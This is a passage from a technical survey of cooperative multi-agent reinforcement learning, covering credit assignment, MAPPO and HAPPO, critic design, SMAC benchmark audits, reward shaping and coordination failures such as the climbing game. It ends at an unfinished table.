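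In the two-by-two table with exact critics, an agent that uses the ordinary, undivided advantage needs about 2.8 times as many episodes as one that uses COMA's to get an equally precise update, because the variance is 1.56 instead of 0.56. The remaining 0.56 comes entirely from the teammate's choice, and COMA can't remove it. Kuba, Wen and colleagues showed that, in general, subtracting a baseline reduces only the variance due to the agent's own action, not the variance due to the state or the teammates' actions.

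COMA has lower variance, but its critic has to estimate the value of even those joint actions the team rarely tries. MAPPO's critic only has to predict the return from each situation, and when $\lambda$ is close to 1, errors in that prediction mostly cancel on average. MAPPO can therefore perform better when data are plentiful and an accurate critic is hard to learn.

Parameter sharing can reduce the noise much further. In the coin-flip game, each agent picks $a_i = +1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the team reward $r$ is the sum. Plain policy gradient changes agent $i$'s log-odds of picking +1 in proportion to $a_i r/2$, which often has the wrong sign in a large team. If all the agents share one set of weights, the updates add up to

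$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i\, r}{2} = \frac{r}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The update to the shared policy is never negative, so no episode pushes the policy the wrong way. When most agents pick −1, the reward is negative, so the update discourages the majority's choice. For a team of a hundred, the average update reaches twice its standard error after about 8 episodes with a shared policy, compared with nearly 400 with separate policies.

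The calculation assumes that the same action is right for every agent. This is roughly true of 27 Marines shooting at the same enemies, but not of a team with specialized roles. Yu and colleagues shared weights between agents in every task except one, where the two agents had different observations and actions, and they report that sharing made learning more efficient. Weight sharing doesn't explain all of MAPPO's success, since Kuba, Chen and colleagues reached a 100% win rate on three SMAC maps with agents that didn't share weights.

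Separating contributions can still help PPO. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a version of MAPPO whose critic learns which agents affect one another's future returns. Each agent's update then leaves out the advantage terms of agents it didn't affect, because those terms add only noise. The earlier server-scheduling experiment, where standard MAPPO did well with two agents but badly with ten, also suggests that averaging out this noise can require too much data as teams grow.

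### Keeping the teammates steady

Clipping may matter more in a team than for a single agent because it also limits how fast each agent's teammates change. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, removed clipping from both the policy and the critic in IPPO. Without it, IPPO did poorly on all six SMAC maps they tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up the difference. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO often ended with worse policies when $\epsilon$ was 0.2 or more. A value of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently strong final results. Making 15 passes over each batch instead of 5 or 10 also hurt performance on hard maps, perhaps because it let the policies move further between batches.

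Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, argue that the sum of all the agents' policy changes is what matters. They measure each change by *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute changes in an agent's action probabilities. If every ratio stays within $\epsilon$ of 1, each agent's total variation is at most $\epsilon/2$, so the sum for $n$ agents is at most $n\epsilon/2$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, that limit is 0.2 for two agents and 2.7 for 27. Larger teams should therefore need tighter clipping, and in the paper's experiments the best clipping range did depend strongly on the number of agents.

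They also present a lower bound on the change in return as a guarantee of improvement, but at ordinary settings the bound is never positive. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated gain, and the penalty is at least $n\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest estimated gain possible for a policy change of that size. For two agents with a discount factor of 0.99, that is 198 times. Smaller steps don't help because they shrink both in proportion. The better argument for small steps comes from plain policy gradient, where the agents' separate gradients together form the gradient of team return.

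Value normalization helps by making the critic easier to train. The returns that the critic must predict can change greatly during training, so Yu and colleagues rescale them using a running mean and standard deviation. This was essential in Spread, where agents must cover a set of landmarks and returns range from below −200 to 0. It also helped on several SMAC maps. Rescaling adds no information about which agents earned the reward.

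### Does a centralized critic reduce noise or add it?

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an accurate centralized critic gives each agent the same expected gradient as an accurate local one, provided that the centralized critic sees everyone's histories. The reason is that the local value is an average of the centralized one:

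$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\,\big]$$

A local critic averages over the teammates' histories and actions while it learns. With a centralized critic, the averaging happens later, over many policy updates. The expected update is the same, so a centralized critic doesn't by itself improve coordination, and it adds variance to the updates. In the two-by-two table, an exact local critic values A at 0.5 and B at 4.5, whatever the teammate does. If agent 1 computes its advantages from these values, it gets the same update in every episode, so the variance is zero.

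This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who expect global information to reduce variance, but the effect depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. Suppose a coin flip that the agent can't observe adds either 0 or 10 to the team reward. If the algorithm uses the critic's value in place of the return, a local critic averages over the flip, while a centralized critic passes the flip's effect on to the agent as noise. If the algorithm instead subtracts the critic's prediction from the observed return, the return already contains the flip's effect, and only a critic that observes the flip can remove it. MAPPO with $\lambda$ near 1 is closer to this second case, so the theorem doesn't show that its centralized critic adds noise.

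The theorem also assumes that the critics are accurate. A local critic can be harder to learn because it has to infer teammates' behavior from one agent's limited view. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe a tradeoff in practice between the bias of an inaccurate critic and the variance of a centralized one. They found no large performance gap between critic types on most common benchmarks, though local critics did better where the task favored stable policies. They also proved that a critic that sees only the true state, without the agents' histories, can bias the gradient by an unlimited amount, so they recommend giving a centralized critic both the state and the histories.

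The choice of critic input made a large difference to MAPPO. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO won 80% of battles on the corridor map, while an early version of MAPPO won none. A year later, Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO won 100% on the same map. One likely reason for the improvement, based on their experiments, is the critic's input. Joining all the agents' observations into one long input worked badly, especially in large teams. The game's summary of the state worked better but fell short on hard maps, probably because it leaves out details such as which actions an agent can take. Adding the agent's own observation to the summary gave strong results.

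### What SMAC was testing

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained "open-loop" MAPPO and QMIX agents, which could see only the time step and their own ID number and so could learn only a schedule of actions. On four SMAC maps, MAPPO's open-loop agents did as well as agents with full observations. On 27m_vs_30m, they did clearly worse but still won often.

The schedules worked because SMAC battles begin with the same units in the same places and then unfold with little randomness. When the researchers predicted a trained QMIX team's value from the time step alone, the typical error was less than 12% of the average value on all but one of the maps they tested.

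SMAC results are therefore weak evidence that agents can cope with limited information, but this problem affects some of MAPPO's results more than others. Open-loop agents couldn't learn a good policy on 6h_vs_8z, corridor, 5m_vs_6m or 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where MAPPO won 84% to 100% of games. So MAPPO's large lead over QMIX on 6h_vs_8z can't come from a memorized schedule of actions, though its lead on 27m_vs_30m might. Open-loop success shows only that agents don't need to react to what they see. Agents following a schedule can still coordinate, because they can learn in training to shoot the same enemy at the same moment.

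SMACv2, a revised benchmark from the same researchers, randomizes the units and their starting positions and gives each type of unit a more realistic range. Open-loop agents can't learn a good policy on any of its maps. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO on SMACv2, and much better on two maps, although MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training ended. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically. These results come from three runs per method.

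*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of audit to 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, using IPPO and MAPPO without parameter sharing. Giving the agents memory significantly improved returns in only 16 scenarios. But in 30, an agent's past behavior helped predict what a teammate did next, even after accounting for the teammate's own history. So the agents' actions were often related even where the task didn't require memory. This may be because one agent was responding to the other, but it could also come from a fixed convention or from something both agents react to.

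### HAPPO: updating one agent at a time

MAPPO updates all its agents at once, and changes that would each help alone can be harmful together. This happens in the earlier example from Kuba, Chen and colleagues, where the reward is the product of two agents' numbers.

HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent PPO) updates the agents one after another. In the example, the agents' means start at −0.25 and 0.25, and each can move by up to 1. The first agent moves to 0.75. The second agent's best move is now up instead of down, so it goes to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

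The method relies on splitting the joint advantage into one term per agent, taken in order. Each agent's term is the change in expected return once its action is known, given the actions of the agents before it. Suppose both agents in the two-by-two table choose each action with equal probability, and both happen to play B. Agent 1's choice raises the expected reward from 2.5 to 4.5, and agent 2's raises it from 4.5 to 8. Their terms, 2 and 3.5, add up to the joint advantage of 5.5. Unlike the sums in VDN, this split is exact in every game, because each change is measured from the expected return after the previous agent's action.

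HAPPO avoids needing a separate critic for each term by multiplying the joint advantage by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated. The next agent uses the result in its clipped objective. If an earlier agent has become 1.2 times as likely to take the action it took in some episode, that episode counts 1.2 times as much. The product of these ratios can become noisy in large teams. With nine earlier agents whose ratios all lie between 0.8 and 1.2, it can range from 0.13 to 5.2. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) describes a method that uses clipping to control this noise but gives up some joint improvement.

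Kuba, Chen and colleagues prove that an idealized version of sequential updating never lowers the team return. Each agent maximizes its expected gain minus a penalty for changing its policy. An agent can always get zero by staying as it is, so no agent's term has to be negative. The proof requires:

- every agent to see the full state and have its own weights;
- exact advantages for every state and joint action;
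- a penalty based on the largest policy change in any state, multiplied by $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest advantage.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the penalty is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps. HAPPO replaces the penalty with clipping and estimates the advantages from samples, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. In experiments on SMAC, HAPPO and MAPPO both won every battle on the three maps tested. HAPPO did better than MAPPO in simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents that need different policies.

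Even the idealized method is only guaranteed to approach an equilibrium of the team game. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each have three actions. If they choose the same action, the team earns 5, 10 or 20, depending on the action. If they choose different actions, it loses 20. When both agents start with a 60% chance of choosing the action worth 5, simultaneous and sequential updates both lead them to settle on that action. Neither agent gains by switching alone, so a guarantee that the return never falls doesn't help the team reach 20.

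### Standing in 2025 and 2026

PPO methods are still standard baselines. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), an open-ended survival and crafting benchmark, uses MAPPO as its main baseline. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), MAPPO and IPPO did well in most scenarios, and IPPO outperformed MAPPO in three. The benefit of a centralized critic therefore still varies with the task.

Matsunaga and colleagues say that MAPPO and HAPPO are the best existing methods that learn from fresh episodes without a replay buffer, based on three benchmarks (a robot warehouse, SMACv2 and simulated robots). QMIX learned nothing useful in the warehouse, but on SMACv2 it had higher average returns than HAPPO on all five tested maps.

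Matsunaga and colleagues' own PPO-based method did at least as well as MAPPO on all three benchmarks with the same settings, and its lead in the warehouse was largest with 8 and 12 robots. It treats the agents as acting in sequence, and its critics re-estimate the team's value after accounting for each agent's action probabilities. They describe this as a natural form of credit assignment. But those probabilities follow from the state and the earlier agents' probabilities, so an exact critic would already have accounted for them, and its estimate would change only by the discount. All the agents would then receive the same advantage up to a constant factor, much as in MAPPO. The improvement may instead come from how inexact critics behave, for example if their errors partly cancel when several critics estimate the same value.

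## Must every agent be rewarded for the team's result?

An agent does not have to be rewarded for the team's result. A team can earn a higher return when its members train on other rewards, as long as those rewards lead to actions that help the team. In the three-by-three table with 8 in the corner, agents that start by acting at random learn to avoid the 8 when trained on the shared reward. If a designer instead gives each agent 1 point for choosing the first of its three actions and nothing for the others, both learn to choose that action and the team earns 8, although neither agent ever receives the team reward.

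This designer already knows the answer, and helpful individual rewards are harder to find when nobody does. Difference rewards avoid the problem because they rank each agent's actions in the same order as the team reward, but other individual rewards are not guaranteed to do this.

### Rewards that make up for short planning

A reward function can both evaluate the team's behavior and guide each agent's choices. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) uses separate functions for these two purposes. The team reward is used for evaluation, and an algorithm searches for the set of individual guidance rewards that leads to the highest team reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) had earlier defined good rewards for a single agent as those that lead to evolutionary success.

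Liu and colleagues tested the idea on two grid games with two agents each:

- **Food-Shelter.** The shelter is at the bottom of a grid seven squares high and five wide, and food appears at the top of one of five corridors. Gathering food earns the team 1 point. The shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step, and every step it stays broken costs 1 point. Ideally, one agent gathers while the other repairs.
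- **Pursuit.** On a five-by-five grid, the agents earn 1 point by pinning a prey in a corner. Neither needs a special role.

The agents know the rules and see the whole grid, but they can't communicate. Before each move, an agent simulates possible futures, predicting its partner's moves from past behavior. In the first version of the study, *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, agents looked 2 to 8 steps ahead and simulated 50 to 500 futures per decision.

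Food is at least six moves from the shelter. An agent at the shelter that looks three steps ahead therefore finds no food in any direction, and the team reward $R$ doesn't help it choose where to look. The guidance reward adds a personal term:

$$R_i = R + \theta_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{c_i}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of steps since agent $i$ was last at its current location. A positive $\theta_i$ encourages the agent to visit places it hasn't been recently, and a negative one encourages it to stay where it is. Both values start at zero, and the algorithm adjusts them to raise the team reward.

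On average over 100 runs, agents did better with the learned rewards than with the plain team reward at every level of computing time per decision, even counting the time spent learning the rewards. In Food-Shelter, separate learned rewards did best, one learned reward for both agents did slightly worse, and the plain team reward did far worse. In Pursuit, one learned reward for both agents did best. Giving each agent its own learned reward therefore helped only in Food-Shelter, where the agents needed different roles.

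In Food-Shelter, the learned rewards usually differed as expected, with one agent's $\theta_i$ slightly positive and the other's slightly negative. To measure specialization, Liu and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's gathering and repairs was gathering, then took the difference between the two agents' shares. This difference came close to its maximum of 1 in more runs with learned rewards than with the team reward. They also added an action for standing still, which is useless for gathering. Over a run of 5,000 steps, gatherers guided by the team reward stood still 1,113 times at one planning setting and 683 times at another. With learned rewards, the counts were 185 and 140.

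At the greatest planning depth, agents with the plain team reward specialized at least as much as the others. This supports the paper's explanation that learned rewards compensate for limited planning. Every guidance reward included the full team reward, so the study doesn't show that agents can do without it. *LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) took a similar approach with neural networks, learning an extra reward for each agent and adjusting it to raise the team return.

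### How widely should agents share their rewards?

When the environment pays each agent separately, a designer can choose how many agents pool their rewards. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, studied independent learners in which each member of a team of $n$ receives the average of the members' rewards:

$$TR_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

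Sharing rewards can help agents learn useful actions that earn nothing directly. Suppose visiting a switch makes a reward $r$ available at another location. An agent on its own earns nothing at the switch, but in a team of $n$ agents it receives $r/n$ there if one teammate is collecting the reward at that moment. A larger team makes this more likely. Radke and colleagues prove that environments with this property exist.

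The paper's second theorem is that the information in the team reward falls to zero as the team grows. This can't be right as stated. In the coin-flip game, the average reward carries 1 bit of information about the joint action with one agent and about 4.4 bits with a hundred, because it can take more values. The proof sketch relies on the reward's variance shrinking, but dividing every reward by $n$ doesn't remove information. The information about any one agent's choice does shrink, from 1 bit with one agent to about 0.007 with a hundred. That is enough to support the paper's practical point that sharing rewards too widely makes credit assignment harder.

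The experiments showed the benefit and the cost:

- **4-States.** This game adds two useless locations to the switch example. A lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. Larger teams brought diminishing returns, and their agents learned increasingly similar values for all actions.
- **Cleanup.** Agents earn rewards by picking apples, which regrow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Teams of two and four did best, with half the members cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly covered the same stretch of river.
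- **Neural MMO.** Agents need both food and water. A lone agent earned nothing, teams of two to four did best, and larger teams did worse.

All the agents in these experiments belonged to one team, so a larger team also meant more agents in the environment. Some of the decline could come from crowding, although the agents' more random behavior in larger teams suggests that learning suffered too. The experiments don't directly compare several small teams with a single team of all the agents. Radke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which populations that weren't fully cooperative learned better joint policies than fully cooperative ones.

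Sharing can also be partial. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "team spirit" setting $\tau$ for OpenAI's five-player video game team. Each player is trained on $(1-\tau)$ times its own reward plus $\tau$ times the team's average reward. OpenAI found that a lower $\tau$ reduced the variance of the gradient early in training. The coin-flip game shows why, since with five agents, an agent's own choice accounts for 20% of the variance in its reward when $\tau = 1$ and 90% when $\tau = 0.5$.

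### Individual rewards as temporary help

A reward that helps an agent learn basic skills can later pull it away from the team's goal. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains two policies for each agent. The individual policy learns from frequent individual rewards and chooses the agent's actions in all training episodes. The team policy learns from the team reward in those same episodes, with a correction because the other policy chose the actions.

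Two penalties keep the team policy and the individual policy close to each other. Early in training, the main penalty pulls the team policy toward the individual one so that the team policy learns basic skills. As that penalty fades, the other grows and pulls the individual policy toward the team policy. Only the team policy runs after training.

Wang and colleagues tested the method, called IRAT, on individual rewards of varying quality. In a predator-prey game, a predator earns an individual reward of 5 points for hitting a prey, but the team earns 20 points only if at least two predators hit the same prey. Agents trained on the team reward alone learned almost nothing, because they rarely earned it. Agents trained on the individual rewards alone did fairly well, and those trained with IRAT did better.

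In another game, three agents had to reach a landmark together. The landmark was smaller than an agent, so they had to collide to succeed, but their individual rewards penalized collisions. Agents trained only on individual rewards succeeded less often as training went on. IRAT earned much more team reward than any other method.

The long-run effects were clearer in five-a-side football, where the team reward was 1 for a goal and the individual rewards covered positioning, shooting, passing and possession. Training on individual rewards alone led to more goals at first, but scoring declined after about 15 million steps. IRAT reached 6 goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Training on the team reward alone matched IRAT near the end of the 50 million steps, so in this task individual rewards sped up learning but did not improve the final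 team.

*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019) uses policy gradients to train agents on individual rewards and an evolutionary search to select whole teams by the team reward.

### Reward programs written by a language model

Writing good individual rewards by hand takes expertise and many attempts. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write short programs that give each agent extra rewards. They trained a team with each program and selected the program with the highest task return, which doesn't count the extra rewards. A separate diagnostic tool showed the model which useless actions a program rewarded, or how the program divided credit.

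One test used a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two chefs. One chef has to pass ingredients to the other, who cooks them. A correct soup earns 20 points, split equally between them. With the task reward alone, the team earned nothing in the training time allowed. With the selected program, it averaged 87.2, compared with 65.6 for a hand-written reward and 37.3 for a program the model wrote without the diagnostic tool. Results varied widely across the five training runs, so the lead over the hand-written reward is uncertain.

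The chefs had learned the wrong task from the game's built-in extra rewards, which gave 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one with no value. In 150 test episodes, teams trained with these rewards delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 contained one onion instead of the required three.

Cooperation broke down when the same total credit was divided differently. Under the selected program, the cook received 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 when the cook put an ingredient in the pot. Urgun and Gungor then gave all 6 points to the cook, which left the team's total unchanged. The return fell to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The return under the hand-written reward also fell to 0.4 when only the acting chef received credit. The chefs probably delivered too few soups early in training to learn that supplying ingredients led to reward. The supplier's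 reward didn't favor working against the cook, because the supplier would still have received 10 points for every correct soup.

Individual rewards can also create conflict between agents. If each Fetch player were rewarded only for its own deliveries, two players who met in a narrow corridor would each do better if the other backed out. In language-model teams, rewarding each agent for its own correct answer encourages agents to solve the problem separately, according to *s$^3$* (2026).

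A follow-up, *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), tested whether one reward program could work across related tasks. A language model developed a program on three simulated StarCraft battles, and Urgun then used it unchanged to train new teams on two others. Their average win rate was 89.9%, compared with 51.0% under the game's default rewards. Most of the gain came from a battle of 10 Marines against 11, where the win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1%.

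The comparison tests the whole reward program, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding agents individually. In one development battle, the language model removed a penalty for each unit's own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised several other terms. Wins rose from 22 to 238 out of 256.

### Can a team's objective differ from its members'?

These results support an argument that a team's objective can be separate from its members' objectives. If agents trained on other rewards can achieve higher team return than agents trained on the team reward, then a team can act as though it were maximizing team return when no member was trained to do so.

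Most of the evidence doesn't show that agents can do without the team reward, because the Michigan and Overcooked studies added individual rewards to the team reward or a share of it. Wang and colleagues provide a better test because they trained some teams only on individual rewards. These teams beat teams trained on the team reward in the predator-prey game, so agents don't always need the team reward. But their performance declined in football, which shows that this works only while the individual rewards favor actions that help the team.

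An obvious reply is that the team's objective still guides the process that chooses the rewards. Liu and colleagues adjusted the guidance rewards to raise the team reward, and Urgun and Gungor selected programs by task return. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents playing Capture the Flag, a team video game, that each learn an internal reward to supplement the rare signal from winning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that an outer search adjusts these rewards and replaces weaker agents with better ones.

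The reply is correct that the training process as a whole still optimizes the team's result, but it doesn't show that each agent has the team's objective. In the table example, the designer wants the team to earn 8, but training rewards each agent only for choosing a particular action.

An agent trained for its own profit may need to estimate the group's future return. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), agents bid at each step to be the one that acts. The winner pays the second-highest bid, then receives any reward from the environment plus the winning bid at the next step. Suppose opening a door earns nothing, but going through it earns 8. Without discounting, an agent that can go through the open door should bid 8. The agent that opens the door will receive that 8, so it should also bid 8.

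In the auction Chang and colleagues study, each agent trains only on its own profit. They prove that the auction has an equilibrium where every agent bids the return the whole group can expect if that agent acts next and the group then acts optimally. Those bids produce the best policy for the group. The designers built the auction to have this property, and the result applies to agents that take turns and see the full state.

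## Does the trained team act as a single optimizer would?

A trained team sometimes acts as a single optimizer of the team reward would, but no general training method guarantees it. Whether the team does so also depends on how much the optimizer is assumed to know.

### Three standards for a team

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a guessing game that, with one rule changed, shows the difference between a trained team and a single optimizer. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. If she doesn't end it, Bob can either end it for a reward of 1 or name an animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Bob sees the light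 in the original game, but suppose first that he can't.

A planner with everyone's information gets a reward of 10, because it can have Bob name the pet Alice saw without any deduction from the reward.

The team optimum is 7. Bob acts only on what he sees, so Alice has to pay 3 points to show him the pet.

The team can earn as little as 1 at an equilibrium of the game. Suppose Alice always ends the game, and Bob would end it too if he got a turn, even after seeing the pet. If Alice alone changed her policy and showed him the pet, the team would get −3 + 1 = −2. If Bob alone changed his, the team would still get 1, because he never gets a turn.

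A shortfall shows that a team could have done better only when it is measured against the team optimum, because some set of separate policies would then have earned more.

Training guarantees an equilibrium at most. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) write in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play, in which agents train and play with the same partners, reaches an equilibrium if it converges, though possibly an inefficient one. This is slightly too strong for policy gradient methods, which Peshkin and colleagues proved can stop at a local optimum that isn't an equilibrium.

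### Climbing to 7 and stopping there

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier's climbing game, from 1998, has no hidden information, so the planner and the team optimum earn the same. Two agents each choose A, B or C. The rows are agent 1's choice and the columns are agent 2's:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 11 & -30 & 0 \\ -30 & 7 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A single optimizer would have both agents choose A and collect 11. Separate learners that begin by choosing at random are likely to end up elsewhere. While agent 2 picks each action a third of the time, agent 1's average rewards are

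$$A:\ \tfrac{11-30+0}{3} \approx -6.3 \qquad B:\ \tfrac{-30+7+6}{3} \approx -5.7 \qquad C:\ \tfrac{0+0+5}{3} \approx 1.7$$

Agent 2's averages are −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. Both agents therefore learn to choose C, and the team earns 5.

From there the agents improve the team's reward one at a time. While agent 2 plays C, agent 1 switches from C to B, which raises the reward from 5 to 6. Agent 2 then switches from C to B too, which raises it to 7. They stop there because the reward would fall to −30 if either agent moved to A alone. An agent would prefer A to B only if its partner, choosing between the same two actions, played A more than 47% of the time.

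Exploration can end the climb even earlier. Suppose each agent plays its favored action except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of games, when it picks one of the other two at random. When both agents favor C, agent 1's expected reward is $6 - 17.5\epsilon$ from B and $5 - 5\epsilon$ from C, so it switches to B only if $\epsilon$ is below 8%. Agent 2's expected reward is then $7 - 22\epsilon$ from B and $6 - 3.5\epsilon$ from C, so it follows only if $\epsilon$ is below about 5.4%. If both agents keep exploring in 10% of games, they continue to favor C, the joint action worth 5.

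A central learner that chooses among the nine joint actions only has to try the top left one to discover that its reward is 11. Distributed Q-learning, which never lowers an estimate, would also find this joint action, because the best reward each agent has received for A is 11. With ordinary learners, every step raises the team reward, but the team still ends up 4 points below what a single optimizer would get.

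### When two joint plans are equally good

A team can also fail because it has several equally good options. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the team earns 1 point only if they choose differently. The game has two optimal joint actions, and nothing in the rules favors either.

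This is the two-agent case of the game Kuba, Chen and colleagues used to show the limits of a shared policy. Without role labels, agents that share one policy choose different actions at most half the time.

Policy gradient can solve a game that rewards two agents with 1 for choosing different actions and 0 otherwise, if the agents have separate policies. If they pick action 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, and its slope in $p$ is $1 - 2q$. When both probabilities start at one half, both slopes are zero. But randomness in the sampled games soon moves one agent's probability away from one half, and the other agent then earns more by favoring the action the first now picks less often. Fu and colleagues prove that such learners can reach one of the two optima.

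They also prove that no value decomposition method that satisfies IGM can represent this game's rewards exactly. If agent 1 scores action 1 above action 2, a joint action where it plays action 2 can't count as optimal. If both agents score their two actions equally, all four joint actions get the same value.

The paper's proof doesn't support its conclusion that these methods fail to converge here. Suppose a VDN team already prefers the pair (1, 2) and explores only a little. The best additive fit correctly gives that pair a value of 1 and gives 0 to each pair produced by one agent deviating. The only error is the value of −1 for (2, 1), which the agents rarely try, so the team keeps choosing correctly. If both agents instead prefer action 1, the fit correctly gives a value of 1 to a switch by one agent, but it gives 2 to a switch by both, which is really worth 0. If both agents switch together,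 they clash again on action 2, and the same thing can happen in reverse.

Fu and colleagues also tested a version that unfolds over time. Two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must wait while the other crosses. At each step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. The best possible score is −0.48.

| Method | Average score over three runs |
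|---|---|
| QPLEX | −1.48 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| Policy gradient, one network, no role labels | −0.64 |
| Policy gradient, one network with role labels | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 |

The shared network with role labels does as well as separate networks. The obstacle is therefore that the agents act alike, and sharing weights does no harm once they can tell their roles apart. StarCraft results are consistent with this: when 5 Marines fought 6, a shared network won 89% of the time with role labels and 35% without them, while separate networks won 44%. When 6 Hydralisks fought 8 Zealots, the labeled shared network won 88% of the time and separate networks won 11%, perhaps because each separate network has less data to learn from.

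In football, the better of the two policy gradient versions beat the best value decomposition method in five of six scenarios. The exception was a simple drill with two attackers, where the policy gradient version won 53% of the time and value decomposition won 87%. Fu and colleagues suspect that rewards for moving the ball toward the goal led the policy gradient players to a poor local optimum.

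They also trained agents that see their teammates' choices for the current step before making their own, as the parts of a central controller would. On one StarCraft map, two Marines trained this way learned to stand still and take turns shooting. The enemy moves toward whoever attacks it, so it turned back and forth between them until it died. Marines that chose separately never discovered this in the experiments and kept running to stay out of reach. In principle, separate agents could follow the same alternating schedule by counting steps, so the difference is probably that training didn't find it.

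### A favor that the partner can't see

Sometimes an agent has to learn an action that increases the team's reward only after its partner has learned to use it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) isolates this problem in a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each gets another 1 when both doors are open. For both doors to open, the first agent to use the key must then drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so one that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it. Malenfant and Richards call the drop a "hidden gift".

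An agent isn't penalized for dropping the key after use, but dropping it adds no reward until the partner has learned to pick it up and open a door. If the agent always holds on to the key, the partner can't practice this.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine methods, including VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, COMA, MAPPO, independent PPO and plain actor-critic policy gradient, with ten runs each. Agents trained with each of the nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN agents stopped dropping the key entirely. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key.

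VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and COMA also missed most of the individual rewards and didn't reliably learn even to fetch the key and open a door, so their failure isn't specific to cooperation. MAPPO's result is better evidence about cooperation, because its agents learned their own part of the task but left out the part that helps their partner.

Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no real difference. Adding each agent's own last action to its input helped, because an agent with memory could then connect a key drop with the reward that arrived later. With this change, plain policy gradient agents opened both doors much more often than random agents, though results varied widely between runs. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's clipping may be part of the reason, although clipping helped IPPO and MAPPO in StarCraft.

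Adding a correction to the gradient, meant to account for how the shared reward shifts as the partner learns, made the successful agents more consistent. A version that uses only the agent's own policy had the lowest variance and was steadier than LOLA, an older method that needs access to the partner's policy. The derivation of the correction moves a gradient from a log-probability onto the reward, which isn't valid in general, so the case for the correction rests on the experiments.

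The task mixes individual and collective rewards, so it isn't a pure test of a shared team reward. The individual reward gives an agent a reason to take the key, but only the collective reward gives it a reason to drop the key afterward. The two rewards don't conflict once an agent's door is open, and Malenfant and Richards report that removing either one made success rarer. A single controller of both agents would have good reason to drop the key, because it would also control the agent that picks it up.

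### Mixing members of different teams

If Bob can see the light again in the pet-guessing game, Alice can tell him about the pet without losing any reward, and the team optimum rises to 10. But two codes work equally well, "on" for cat or "on" for dog. If we pair an Alice trained on one code with a Bob trained on the other, Bob guesses wrong every time and the team loses 10.

Researchers look for such private codes using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The table compares self-play and cross-play scores from Hu, Lerer and colleagues; Forkel and colleagues; and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). Hanabi scores are out of 25. Yokai is another cooperative card game, and Overcooked V2 is a revised version of the cooking game.

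| Game | How the team came about | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
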